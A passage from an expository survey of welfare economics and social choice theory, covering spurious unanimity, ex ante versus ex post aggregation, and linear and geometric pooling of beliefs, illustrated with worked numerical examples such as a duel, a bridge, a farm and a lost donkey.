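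With these utilities, a man wants to fight only if he puts his own chance of winning above five in six. Hugo and Felix can't both have such a high chance, so they would never both want the duel if they held the same belief about their chances. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the group should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel. They do not claim that the duel should not take place.

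The duel is an easy case for critics of the Pareto principle, because somebody dies and total utility is negative whoever wins. Mongin and Pivato give a milder example. If a project goes ahead, one person will gain 20 units of utility and the other will lose 10, and who gains depends on the state of the world. Each person gives a probability of 0.6 to the state in which they gain, so each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. Like the duellists, they disagree about the facts and about which result is better, and Mongin and Pivato doubt that the Pareto principle should apply to them. Yet the utilities add up to +10 in both states, so a group that weighs the two people equally would accept the project whichever state it thought more likely. Spurious unanimity can therefore favour a good choice as well as a bad one.

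### Mongin's argument from reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, objects to the principle without adding up anyone's utilities. His example is a proposed bridge between a poor country, L, and its fast-growing, westernised neighbour, T. Some people in L want their old way of life to disappear, and they expect the bridge to bring in enough goods, people and techniques from T to end it. Everyone else in L treasures that way of life and expects the bridge only to make it a little more convenient, because they think L is too small to interest T's businessmen. Everyone in L therefore wants the bridge, and an international organisation will fund it as soon as they agree. Mongin holds that the organisation should not base its case for funding on their agreement.

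His argument has three premises:

1. Whoever decides for the group must have reasons for ranking the unanimously preferred option higher.
2. The members' preferences are not reasons in themselves.
3. The reasons must come from nothing except the members' preferences and the members' own reasons for them.

Since preferences alone are not reasons, the organisation can draw only on its members' reasons. In L these conflict, because one camp wants the bridge because it expects upheaval and the other because it expects none. Choosing between these reasons would require a further principle of arbitration, which the third premise excludes. So the agreement gives the organisation no compelling reason to build.

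Defenders of the Pareto principle have to reject the second premise because they think unanimous preferences are enough. Mongin supports the premise with ordinary cases. Even if everybody prefers reading to gymnastics, it doesn't follow that they should read instead of exercising, or that libraries should get more money. People also don't always prefer what is good for them, as when they smoke. And they may want a bridge without having considered how it will redirect trade.

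One can also question whether the members' reasons conflict. Hugo's belief and values together favour the duel, and so do Felix's. The conflict appears only when one separates the beliefs from the values. Someone with Hugo's belief and Felix's values would expect 0.85 × (−5) + 0.15 × 1 = −4.10 from the duel, as would someone with Felix's belief and Hugo's values. A defender of the principle can reply that nobody holds these mixed views. But a group that has to form its own view about who will win can accept at most one man's reason for fighting. Mongin's argument is therefore convincing for a group that needs a single view of the facts, and less so for one that only has to record what its members want.

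Mongin doesn't claim that the unanimous choice is wrong. The organisation may decide that one camp is right and build the bridge for that camp's reasons, but then it isn't relying on unanimity. His argument assumes only that the group needs reasons and must take them from its members. It doesn't require the group to maximise expected utility, whereas people who reject the Pareto principle because of the impossibility theorem first have to show that the group should satisfy Savage's axioms.

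He considers applying the principle only when the members rank both the probabilities and the outcomes alike. He finds even this too permissive because people with different private information can agree on a judgement that their combined information refutes, as in an example with an urn.

Mongin also extends the argument to choices without uncertainty, where it is less persuasive. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end L's old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want the old way of life gone but would rather the poor stayed as they are, since comfortable people demand a say in politics. Sentimentalists want the poor to be more comfortable but would like to keep the old way of life. Each group cares more about what it gains than about what it loses, so both support the bridge. Mongin thinks this agreement doesn't count either.

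But most political compromises work like this. If each camp values its gain at 3 and its loss at −1, both come out ahead by 2, and every weighted sum with positive weights favours the bridge. Nobody has to be mistaken. In the duel, by contrast, the men would no longer agree if they shared a belief, whatever it was. This suggests that spurious unanimity is a problem more because the beliefs contradict each other than because people have different reasons.

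### How often such agreement arises

Mongin shows how to construct cases of spurious unanimity for any two people whose beliefs differ and who rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Suppose Ada prefers outcome $c$ to outcome $d$, and Ben prefers $d$ to $c$. Suppose also that Ada thinks some event $E$ more likely than not, while Ben thinks it less likely than not. Let act $a$ lead to $c$ if $E$ happens and to $d$ if it doesn't, and let act $b$ do the reverse. For each person $i$, the expected utility of $a$ minus that of $b$ is

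$[2p_i(E) - 1]\,[u_i(c) - u_i(d)].$

The two brackets are both positive for Ada and both negative for Ben, so their product is positive for each person. Ada and Ben therefore agree on $a$, although they disagree about which event is more likely and which outcome is better.

A suitable event $E$ can be constructed even when Ada's and Ben's beliefs are closer together. Suppose she gives a dry summer a probability of 0.9 and he gives it 0.7, so both think it likely. Let $E$ be the event that the summer is dry and a roulette wheel with a 62.5 per cent chance of red comes up red. Ada's probability for $E$ is 0.9 × 0.625, or about 0.56, and Ben's is about 0.44, so only Ada thinks $E$ more likely than not. Under Savage's axioms, one can divide events finely enough to do this without a wheel. So any difference in beliefs, combined with one pair of outcomes that the two people rank in opposite ways,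 produces infinitely many cases of spurious unanimity.

These cases are drawn from all conceivable acts, but a real group chooses from a short list. The agreement can also be weak. If Ada's probability were 0.51 and Ben's 0.50, the same method would produce two acts whose expected utilities differed, for each person, by only about 1 per cent of the gap between $c$ and $d$. But the impossibility theorem requires only that such acts be conceivable. According to Mongin and Pivato, every proof of it must at some point apply the Pareto principle to a case of spurious unanimity. Gilboa and colleagues recover a version of Harsanyi's theorem by applying the principle only to lotteries.

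People who agree on a range of probabilities can still reach a consensus based on contradictory beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians who share a set of beliefs but reach a consensus through disagreements about both tastes and beliefs.

### The case for respecting the choice anyway

People who defend the ex ante Pareto principle often appeal to consent, since a decision that everyone concerned has agreed to seems legitimate, whatever each of them expected. Mongin discusses this idea as the principle of democratic sovereignty, under which political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people. He replies that a decision differs from a preference. Voters might, for strategic reasons, unanimously elect a president whom some of them consider the worst of three candidates. The election is legitimate although they have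 no unanimous preference. He grants that spurious agreement is probably a problem for democratic sovereignty too, but not one serious enough to call that principle into question.

If that is right, a unanimous referendum in L could make it legitimate to build the bridge, even if the same people's preferences could not show that the bridge is a good idea. Similarly, someone could let Hugo and Felix fight because adults are entitled to risk their own lives, and still think it would be better if they went home.

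The argument from consent is strongest when the people who choose also bear the risk. Hugo and Felix do, if we leave out their families, but the bridge would also affect children who had no say. Hayashi and Lombardi (2016), in *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs*, ask how far people should be responsible for their own beliefs. Their model uses a cautious rule that values each act at its lowest expected utility under a set of beliefs. The group prescribes this rule to each member if it judges by the members' expected well-being, and to itself if it judges by results. If the set included even odds, the duel would be worth at most 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2 to each man, however confident he felt.

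A classic objection to the Pareto principle, which Mongin and Pivato call stringent, is that it gives people the final say on facts as well as values. Values are neither correct nor incorrect, so the group has to take them as given, but it can use evidence to dispute a person's probabilities.

This objection applies to far more than spurious unanimity. In the farm example, if Ada and Ben both gave a wet summer a probability of 0.7, maize would be worth 7 to each of them, while beans would be worth 6 to Ada and 3 to Ben, so both would want maize. They would hold the same belief and rank the three harvests in the same order. An official who gave a wet summer a probability of 0.2 would value maize at 2 + 2 = 4 and beans at 6 + 3 = 9, and would plant beans. Someone who objects only to spurious unanimity can side with Ada and Ben here, while someone who thinks that people have no authority over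 facts can side with the official. The case for siding with the official depends heavily on whether officials forecast better than farmers.

It also matters whether the people who agree are advisers or owners. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes experts who all value an act at 100 but hold different beliefs. Their differences make the decision maker doubt the consensus, so she takes a safe option instead. The paper finds it more plausible to require her to follow a unanimous panel when she has enough confidence in it. That seems reasonable for advisers, whom she consults only because they may know better than she does. But Ada and Ben also own the farm and will live on what it grows, so doubts about their forecasts are a weaker reason to overrule them.

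A more technical defence relies on the words "as if" in Savage's theorem. If a person's probabilities and utilities only summarise a pattern of choices, there may be no separate beliefs that could contradict each other. Hugo's wish to fight fits a 0.85 probability of winning, with utilities of 1 for winning and −5 for dying. It fits a probability of 0.5 equally well, with utilities of 1.7 and −1.5, since 0.5 × 1.7 − 0.5 × 1.5 is also 0.10. If we describe Felix in the same way, the men agree that the odds are even, and their utilities add up to +0.2 whoever wins, so the equal-weight sum now favours the duel.

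Offering Hugo bets on the result, the usual way to separate the two descriptions, works only if money is worth the same to him whoever wins. It isn't, because he would have no use for his winnings if he died.

So a record of choices is not enough to show that unanimity is spurious. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), whose condition covers only acts on which beliefs agree, acknowledges that the beliefs and utilities in the representation must also be the person's actual reasons for choosing. Mongin makes a similar assumption when he limits his argument to reflective people who can state their reasons. The technical defence is therefore serious when we know only what people chose, but weak when they tell us what they expect, as the two camps in L could.

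No published experiment seems to have tested whether ordinary people think a group should follow a unanimous choice of this kind. Until one does, the examples test only the intuitions of the theorists who use them and their readers.

### Judging by expectations or by results

The debate about spurious unanimity grew out of an older one in welfare economics. On the *ex ante* approach, the group works out how good each act is for each member, given that member's own beliefs, and then respects any unanimous preference. On the *ex post* approach, the group works out how good each possible outcome is for the group as a whole, and then averages those values across the possible states using its own beliefs about how likely each state is. When everyone has the same beliefs, a group that adds up utilities can follow both approaches. Mongin and Pivato restate the impossibility theorem as the result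 that the two approaches are incompatible when beliefs differ.

Starr (1973), in *Optimal Production and Allocation Under Uncertainty*, made an early case for judging by results. He studied markets in which people buy contracts that deliver goods only if a certain state occurs. Economists had shown that such markets are efficient, meaning that no other distribution would raise one person's expected utility without lowering someone else's. Starr called this a "normative dead end", because we care about results more than expectations.

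For a numerical illustration of his point, suppose Ada and Ben own equal shares of 100 sacks of grain this year and 100 next year, whatever the weather. Ada gives a dry summer a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.2. If each person's utility is the sum of the logarithms of what they eat in the two years, a competitive market leads to:

| | This year | Next year, if dry | Next year, if wet |
|---|---|---|---|
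| Ada | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| Ben | 50 | 20 | 80 |

If the summer is dry, both would have done better had Ada eaten 60 sacks this year and 70 the next, leaving 40 and 30 for Ben. (Adding logarithms ranks the options the same way as multiplying the amounts, and 60 × 70 is more than 50 × 80, and 40 × 30 is more than 50 × 20.) If the summer is wet, the opposite change would have helped them both. Starr proves that some such loss is certain if people's probabilities for the state that occurs differ enough. But he also points out that no single redistribution made in advance would have left everyone better off in every state. If Ada and Ben had held the same belief, whatever it was, they would have kept their equal shares and avoided the loss.

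The same contracts raise a problem of consistency over time. Both people want to sign them, so an ex ante group approves. But after a dry summer, a group that adds up their utilities would rather give each of them 50 sacks than let Ada have 80 and Ben 20, so it has a reason to cancel the contracts it approved. The economist Peter Hammond defended the ex post approach in the early 1980s partly by arguing that a group should be consistent over time. A defender of the ex ante approach can answer that people could not rely on contracts if the group cancelled them whenever one side lost.

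Diamond objected that tossing a coin for a prize is fairer than giving it to Ada outright. His objection belongs to the same dispute, although everyone agrees on the odds of a fair coin. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a group should meet the same standards of rationality as a person, and Sen objected that this takes for granted what those standards are. Harsanyi's deeper reply was that a "great lottery of life" had already decided who would be Ada and who would be Ben, so even the outright gift follows a fair draw. Mongin and Pivato think one can counter this with a 2010 argument by Simon Grant and colleagues, who deny that a lottery over who one is has to satisfy the same axioms as a lottery over what one gets. According to *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, Diamond's approach relaxes the rationality requirements on the group, while the approach of Hammond and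 John Broome gives up the Pareto principle.

A group that gives up the principle and judges by results can overrule its members even when their agreement isn't spurious. In another of Mongin and Pivato's examples, a fair coin decides which of two people gets a utility of 9 and which gets 81, so each expects 45. Under an alternative, the coin decides who gets 25 and who gets 64, so each expects 44.5. Both people prefer the first gamble, and they agree about the coin. But if the group adds up the square roots of their utilities, to favour whoever ends up worse off, it scores the first gamble at 3 + 9 = 12 and the alternative at 5 + 8 = 13, however the coin lands. The group then overrules both members for the sake of equality.

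Broome (1991), in *Weighing Goods*, rejected the Pareto principle on different grounds, calling it "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it links people's preferences to the general good. He thought one should link either preferences to what should come about, as democracy does, or each person's good to the general good. A democratic principle might let the men in the duel fight because both want to. But if we judge each man's good by the same belief about who will win, the duel is bad for at least one of them. Mongin also separates preference from welfare, but unlike Broome he leaves room for a unanimity principle about preferences if it takes people's reasons into account.

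*Flipping and ex post aggregation* (Hild, Jeffrey and Risse, 2003) identifies a difficulty with the ex post approach itself, which is that the group's verdict can depend on how finely outcomes are described. If "the duel takes place" is a single outcome, it is worth 0.10 to each man, and the group approves. If the description includes who wins, the sum is −4 and the group refuses. If the men also disagree about what would follow from a victory, a still finer description could reverse the verdict again. The paper shows that an ex post group may keep reversing its verdict as it adds more information, even though none of its members ever changes their mind about the acts.

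An ex post theorist can reply that the verdict of −4 is plainly better informed, and that a group should use all the relevant detail it has. That is a good answer for the duel, where the men's deaths are hard to leave out, but it is much less clear where to stop describing a bridge whose effects run on for generations. In *The Instability of Robust Aggregation*, Hild finds that among the rules he calls robust, only those that reduce to ex ante aggregation give verdicts that survive every refinement. Mongin calls the general criticism powerful, and he and Pivato suggest that if the ex ante approach prevails despite its faults, it will be for lack of a genuine alternative. In *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (2019), Mongin and Pivato separate objective from subjective uncertainty and construct two compromises, one of which starts from the ex ante approach and incorporates as much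 of the ex post approach as it can.

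## Averaging beliefs and values separately

Gilboa and colleagues apply the Pareto principle only to lotteries, where all members agree on the probabilities. Under their *restricted Pareto condition*, if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be indifferent too.

Harsanyi's members chose only among lotteries, so this is really his own condition, and one would expect it to yield his weighted sum of utilities. It also restricts how the group forms its beliefs, which is surprising for a condition that applies only where beliefs agree. Write $p_i(E)$ for the probability that member $i$ gives to an event $E$, and suppose that the members and the group all maximise subjective expected utility. Gilboa and colleagues prove that the restricted Pareto condition holds if and only if there are numbers $v_i$, $a_i$ and $b$ such that, for every event $E$ and every outcome $x$,

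$p_0(E) = v_1p_1(E) + \dots + v_np_n(E),$ with $v_1 + \dots + v_n = 1,$

$u_0(x) = a_1u_1(x) + \dots + a_nu_n(x) + b.$

The group thus combines its members' beliefs separately from their utilities. When no belief weight is negative, the group's belief is a weighted arithmetic average of the members' beliefs, which statisticians call *linear pooling*.

### From a fair coin to a weighted average

The proof starts with an event $E$ that every member thinks has a probability of one half, and two outcomes, $x$ and $y$, where the group prefers $x$ to $y$. One act leads to $x$ if $E$ happens and to $y$ if it doesn't, and another act does the reverse. Every member thinks each act has an even chance of leading to $x$, so all members are indifferent between the acts, whatever they think of $x$ and $y$. Both acts are lotteries, so the group must be indifferent too. Since the group prefers $x$ to $y$,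 it can be indifferent between the acts only if it also gives $E$ a probability of one half.

Now take two events, $E$ and $F$, that Ada considers equally likely. Ben also considers them equally likely, though his number may differ from hers. Suppose the group nevertheless gave $E$ a probability of 0.7 and $F$ a probability of 0.6. Toss a fair coin, and let $H$ be the event that either the coin lands heads and $E$ happens, or it lands tails and $F$ does not happen. Ada's probability for $H$ is

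$\tfrac12 p_A(E) + \tfrac12[1 - p_A(F)] = \tfrac12,$

because her probabilities for $E$ and $F$ cancel out. Ben's is one half for the same reason. But the group's is ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.55, and the first step showed that it has to be one half as well. So the group must also consider $E$ and $F$ equally likely.

Each event has a list of the probabilities that the group and its members give it. No real coin is necessary, because a theorem by the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov shows that the average of two such lists is the list of some other event. The theorem requires that anyone who gives an event a positive probability can split it into less likely parts.

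The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the members' probabilities for it. Mixing two lists of members' probabilities mixes the group's probabilities in the same proportion. As in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property. The constant is zero because everyone gives an impossible event a probability of zero, and the weights add up to one because everyone gives a certain event a probability of one.

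The result for utilities also uses Lyapunov's theorem. For any list of probabilities, one can divide the states into events to which the group and all its members assign those probabilities. Every von Neumann–Morgenstern lottery then corresponds to some act, and Harsanyi's theorem applies to these acts.

Conversely, if the belief weights add up to one, the group agrees with its members on the probability of every event they all agree on. Its expected utility for a lottery is then a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant, so it is indifferent whenever they all are.

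### What the weights can be

Belief weights may be negative. Suppose Ada gives a dry summer a probability of 0.7 and Ben gives it 0.6. With weights of 2 and −1, the group's probability is 2 × 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.8, which is higher than either person's. If Ben then raised his estimate to 0.65, the group's probability would fall to 0.75.

If Ada and Ben disagree only about whether the summer will be dry, the theorem does not restrict the group's belief, since any number is such a combination of 0.7 and 0.6. The theorem can restrict the group's belief when there are more states. Suppose a summer can be dry, mild or wet, and Ada and Ben both give a dry summer a probability of 0.5 but disagree about how likely a mild one is. The group must then also give a dry summer a probability of 0.5.

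Ruling out negative weights requires a further condition. Gilboa and colleagues point to one that Mongin used in 1995, which requires the group to think one event at least as likely as another whenever every member does. Strengthening the restricted Pareto condition is not enough. Pivato and Tchouante consider a version in which the group must find one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does. This makes the utility weights zero or more, but the belief weights can still be negative, because they do not affect the group's probabilities for lotteries.

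The theorem also allows a dictator, a member who has all the weight on beliefs, on utilities or on both, but unlike the impossibility theorems, it doesn't require one. Belief weights and utility weights can also be set independently, which seems an advantage. If Ada has kept weather records for twenty years, the farm's decisions can be based entirely on her forecast and still give Ben's interests as much weight as hers.

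### Combinations of views that nobody holds

Averaging beliefs and values separately can lead a group to reject a plan that every member prefers. In one example, Ada gives a dry summer a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.2. The hopeful plan gives each of them a present if the summer turns out as they expect. The gloomy plan gives each of them a present if it doesn't, and also includes chocolates. Ada and Ben both prefer the hopeful plan. But a group that weighs their beliefs and utilities equally gives a dry summer a probability of 0.5, which makes the presents equally likely under either plan, so it prefers the gloomy plan because of the chocolates.

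The algebra shows where that preference comes from. Write $V_{ij}(f)$ for the value of act $f$ according to member $i$'s utilities and member $j$'s belief. Multiplying out the two sums gives, apart from a constant,

$V_0(f) = \sum_i \sum_j a_i v_j V_{ij}(f).$

With utility weights of 1 and belief weights of ½, the terms are:

| | Hopeful plan | Gloomy plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's values, Ada's belief | 8 | 3 |
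| Ben's values, Ben's belief | 8 | 3 |
| Ada's values, Ben's belief | 2 | 9 |
| Ben's values, Ada's belief | 2 | 9 |
| Group (half the total) | 10 | 12 |

Ada's and Ben's own views both favour the hopeful plan, but the group rejects it because of the two mixed views. As with the duel, defenders of the Pareto principle can object that nobody holds the mixed views. However, Ada's forecast bears on Ben's prospects as much as on her own.

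The economists Antoine Billot and Xiangyu Qu turned the comparison in this table into a principle in 2021. Their version of the Pareto principle applies only if every member would still prefer the act after swapping beliefs with any other member. The hopeful plan fails this test, but other agreements pass it even though people disagree about the probabilities. Suppose Ada gives a wet summer a probability of 0.7 and Ben gives it 0.65. Maize is worth 7 to either of them under Ada's belief and 6.5 under Ben's, while beans are worth 6 to Ada and 3 to Ben. Maize is worth more in all four combinations of beliefs and values, so the principle requires the group to plant it. The restricted Pareto condition does not apply here because maize is not a lottery. A group whose weights are all zero or more will plant maize anyway, since every term in its sum favours maize. According to *Reservation of Judgment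 and Robust Collective Decisions*, Billot and Qu's principle also leads to a weighted average of beliefs.

Separate averaging also requires someone to distinguish a person's beliefs from their values, and knowing that Hugo wishes to fight is not enough to do this. The problem is worse if people's utilities depend on the state, because then it is also unclear which utility function the group should count. Pivato and Tchouante report that Duffie and Sprumont reject separate averaging partly for these reasons. Sprumont instead keeps the full Pareto principle and accepts that the group does not maximise subjective expected utility.

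### Groups that keep a range of beliefs

Averaging probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gives exactly 0.5, which suggests a precision the group does not have. In *Utilitarian Preferences with Multiple Priors*, Alon and Gayer (2016) let the group keep a set of beliefs and evaluate each act by its lowest expected utility under any belief in the set. Each member still has a single belief.

Two conditions connect the members' preferences to the group's. The first is the Pareto principle for lotteries. The second compares an event of disputed probability with one whose probability everybody accepts. If every member thinks a dry summer is at least as likely as a 20 per cent chance on a roulette wheel, the group must consider a bet on the dry summer at least as good as the same bet on the wheel. Alon and Gayer prove that these conditions hold exactly when the group's utility is a weighted average of the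 members' utilities and its set of beliefs contains only weighted averages of the members' beliefs.

For Ada and Ben, the set must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If it covers that whole range, a bet that gives Ada a bicycle if the summer is dry is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the group, and so is a bet that gives a bicycle if it is wet. The group would choose a certain gift worth 3 over either bet, whereas a group with a single belief of 0.5 would value each bet at 5 and choose the bet. Disagreement thus makes the group cautious in a way that no member is. If all members share a belief, the group adopts it, so its uncertainty about probabilities comes only from their disagreement. But the conditions also allow a set that contains only 0.5, so they don't determine how much of the disagreement to keep.

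*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker Pareto principle for members whose ranges of beliefs do not overlap. It applies only when members rank all the relevant outcomes, and all mixtures of them, in the same way.

This gives the weighted sum of utilities again. If everyone prefers one lottery to another, they also agree about every mixture of the two, so the principle applies and Harsanyi's argument still works. Each belief in the group's set must be a weighted average of beliefs that the members find plausible. If Ada puts the probability of a dry summer between 0.6 and 0.8, and Ben puts it between 0.2 and 0.3, the group may use any probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. Such a set always exists, but the principle does little to narrow down which beliefs it should contain.

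In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura try to get more guidance from the comparisons that members decline to make. Under their principle, if no member finds one act at least as good as another, the group must not either. This applies whether each member thinks the first act is worse or cannot decide.

The principle fails badly when applied without restriction. In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in one state, and the reverse in the other. Both consider every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible for either state. At the plausible probability most favorable to them, each expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, so neither finds the status quo at least as good as the reform. Under the principle, the group can't find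 it at least as good either. But the utilities add up to −40 in either state, so a group that counts Ann and Bob equally must prefer the status quo whatever it believes. Kurata and Nakamura prove that when members' values are independent, the group can give weight to more than one of them only if those members share a single exact belief, not just a range of plausible ones.

They therefore restrict the principle to acts on which the members' tastes do not conflict. Suppose the reform is worth 30 to both politicians in the first state and −70 in the second. Ann considers probabilities between 0.6 and 0.8 plausible for the first state, and Bob considers those between 0.2 and 0.3 plausible. The reform breaks even at 0.7, so Ann is undecided and Bob is against it. If the group used only the belief 0.8, it would value the reform at 10 and adopt it. The principle of Danan and colleagues permits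 this, but the new principle forbids it. Whichever plausible belief one picks for each member, the group's set must include some weighted average of the two. Picking 0.6 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob shows that the set must include at least one belief between 0.3 and 0.6.

The group also has to keep every belief that all members find plausible. If Ada's range were 0.5 to 0.9 and Ben's 0.1 to 0.6, the group would have to keep everything from 0.5 to 0.6. That seems right as a record of what people think, but it means the group cannot rank some pairs of acts. To decide, it needs an extra rule, such as choosing the act with the best worst case.

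Uncertainty about tastes causes less trouble. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, apply the unrestricted principle to people who agree on all probabilities but have several utility functions each. Suppose Ada is unsure whether a modest harvest is worth 5 or 7 to her, and Ben is unsure whether it is worth 2 or 4 to him. The group must then have a utility function for each of the four combinations, formed as a weighted sum of Ada's and Ben's. This requires only that everyone's utility functions all rank some outcome above some other, and nobody has to be a dictator.

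### Where the utility weights could come from

None of these theorems determines how much each person's utility should count. Brandl's *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* addresses this by scaling each person's utilities to run from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. The group averages everyone's beliefs and adds up the scaled utilities.

Suppose a person joins a group, and the newcomer and the old group are both indifferent between two acts and agree on the outcome probabilities of each. One condition requires the enlarged group to be indifferent as well. Another prevents newcomers from imposing their own belief on the group. Together, these conditions imply that the weight of a person's belief and the weight of their utilities can each depend only on that person's own preferences.

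Rescaling makes the comparison between people depend on which outcomes are included. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, examine which outcomes to include when people agree on all probabilities. They require the group to maximise expected utility, satisfy the strong Pareto condition and ignore who holds which preferences. Kenneth Arrow's theorem rests on two further requirements, and they show that the group has to relax at least one of these. If the group may consider which options are available, it rescales utilities over those options, and if it may instead consider preferences about unavailable options, it rescales over everything that could conceivably happen.

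In the farm example, when Ada and Ben think both summers equally likely, beans are worth 6 to her and 3 to him, and maize is worth 5 to each. If beans and maize are the only options, rescaling over the menu gives each person's favourite a 1 and the other crop a 0, so the crops tie. If the menu also includes leaving the field empty, which is worth 0 to both, beans score 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 and maize scores 0.83 + 1 = 1.83, so maize wins. Adding an option that nobody wants has changed the result, so whoever draws up the menu can influence the choice.

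With only two options, rescaling over the menu amounts to majority voting. Peitler and Schlag show how bad this can be with an example from Pearce. Four children would each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000 if a fifth child died of a curable illness. If these are the only two options on the menu, letting the fifth child die scores 4 and the cure scores 1. Rescaling over all conceivable outcomes, including each of the other children's deaths, makes one extra toy worth almost nothing, and the cure wins. The wider scale is clearly better here, but someone has to decide which outcomes are conceivable. The wider scale also assumes that the distance between worst and best matters equally for everyone, which the axioms do not establish as a fact about well-being.

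### When the conditions only nearly hold

Real groups may follow the Pareto principle only roughly. Suppose that whenever all members find $x$ at least as good as $y$, the group's utility for $x$ is at most $\epsilon$ lower than for $y$. Nascimento (2026) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that the group's utility function then lies within $\epsilon/2$ of some weighted sum of the members' utilities. Under mild technical conditions, the distance to the nearest weighted sum is exactly half the largest violation.

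When people disagree as much as Ada and Ben do, separate averaging can violate the full Pareto principle by a wide margin. Suppose that at most one of them can get a present in each state, and that the group uses a belief of 0.5 and equal weights. Compare the gloomy plan without the chocolates to a version of the hopeful plan in which a present arrives only a quarter of the time. Ada and Ben are each indifferent between these plans, because each plan is worth 2 to each of them (0.2 × 10 = 2 and 0.8 × 0.25 × 10 = 2). But the group values the gloomy plan at 10 and the weakened hopeful plan at 2.5, a gap of 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

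When Ada and Ben want nearly the same things, averaging their beliefs and values separately does come close to a weighted sum of their expected utilities. If their utilities differed by at most 0.5 for every outcome, the group could average their beliefs and adopt Ada's utilities. Its value for every act would be within 0.5 of that sum.

Nascimento also proves an approximate theorem for separate averaging, in which beliefs and utilities have their own margins of error. Suppose the group may deviate from a unanimous ranking of lotteries by up to 1 unit of utility, and may give an event a probability as low as 55 per cent when every member thinks it at least as likely as a 60 per cent chance on the wheel. Then the group's utilities are within 0.5 of a weighted sum, and its probability for any event is within 5 percentage points of a weighted average. The separate theorem therefore does not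 depend on its conditions holding exactly. *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (2022) contains a related result for beliefs alone. The margin for utilities, $\epsilon$, is meaningful only relative to the group's own utility scale, and if it is as large as the whole scale, every group satisfies the condition.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

The main objection to the restricted Pareto condition is that people can agree on a probability because each is missing what the other knows. Mongin illustrated this with an urn, and he and Pivato call it *complementary ignorance*.

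Suppose Ada and Ben's donkey has wandered off. Both started out giving a probability of 3/7 to the north field, 3/7 to the south field and 1/7 to the village. Ada has since searched the south field and Ben the north field, and neither has told the other.

| | North field | South field | Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's belief after her search | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Ben's belief after his search | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
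| Equal average | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

They have time to search either both fields or the village. Each thinks that searching the fields has a 3/4 chance of success, and both want the donkey back. Because they agree on the probabilities and the outcomes, both searches are lotteries, and the group must prefer the fields. Yet between them, they know that the donkey is in the village. Changing the belief weights doesn't help, because any weighted average of their probabilities for the village is still 1/4.

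Pivato and Tchouante give an example in which the person deciding for the group also has private evidence. All three people give an event a probability of 1/4, although any two people's combined evidence would prove that it is true.

One reply is that Ada and Ben should talk before they decide. Once they have, they no longer agree on the fields, so the condition does no harm. This is a good defence for two people, but a whole country cannot share information this way. Pivato and Tchouante add that anyone who knows the members' beliefs well enough to apply the condition could find the missing information. Ada gives the south field a probability of zero and Ben gives the north field zero, so the group could rule out both before averaging. This works only when the evidence is conclusive and the people who rule something out are right. If Ada had searched in the dark and still gave the south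 field 5 per cent, nobody could tell from that number alone whether it came from a search or a hunch.

Pivato and Tchouante solve this by deriving the utilities from acts whose probabilities people agree on for a better reason. Ada and Ben may disagree about how hot next summer will be, but both will give a probability of about one tenth that the fifth decimal digit of the temperature at noon on a certain day is a 7. If each person's beliefs are spread smoothly over the possible temperatures, their probabilities get closer to one tenth for digits further along. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used this idea in 1912 to explain why people with different beliefs accept the same odds on a roulette wheel. The economist Mark Machina later named it *almost-objective uncertainty*.

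Their Pareto condition applies only to bets on such digits. If all members prefer one bet to another once the digits are far enough along, the group must not settle on the opposite preference. As long as all members strictly prefer some lottery to another, this condition makes the group's utility a weighted sum of theirs, with weights of zero or more. The result also covers many people who do not maximise expected utility, including those who judge each act by its worst case. Searching a field does not change what anyone thinks about a distant decimal digit, so private evidence cannot create a false agreement about these bets.

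The condition does not restrict the group's beliefs. A group could satisfy it and be sure of a wet summer when all its members expect a dry one. Pivato and Tchouante therefore add a separate condition for beliefs. It covers acts with only two possible outcomes, where the group and all its members rank those outcomes the same way. For people who maximise expected utility, this second condition holds exactly when the group's belief is a weighted average of the members' beliefs, with no negative weights.

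But finding the donkey and not finding it are two outcomes of this kind. The condition for beliefs still makes the group search the fields, so complementary ignorance remains a problem for the beliefs even though it no longer affects the utilities. Pivato and Tchouante treat the group's utility as an ethical question and its belief as a question about evidence, and see no reason why one theorem should answer both. A group can therefore add up utilities as Harsanyi proposed and still reject linear pooling. One alternative is to multiply the probabilities, and Franz Dietrich proved a similar theorem for this method in 2021.

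## How to form and update the group's belief

A group that multiplies its members' probabilities can start with the same belief as a group that averages them and still respond differently to new evidence. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities for each state. *Geometric pooling* also gives each member a belief weight $v_i$ of zero or more, with the weights adding up to one, but it uses the weights as powers and multiplies:

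$p_0(s) = c\,p_1(s)^{v_1} \times \dots \times p_n(s)^{v_n},$

where the number $c$ rescales the results so that they add up to one over all states.

Suppose again that Ada gives a dry summer a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.2. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 0.5. Geometric pooling gives √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 for a dry summer and the same for a wet one, and rescaling turns both into 0.5.

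### What happens when evidence arrives

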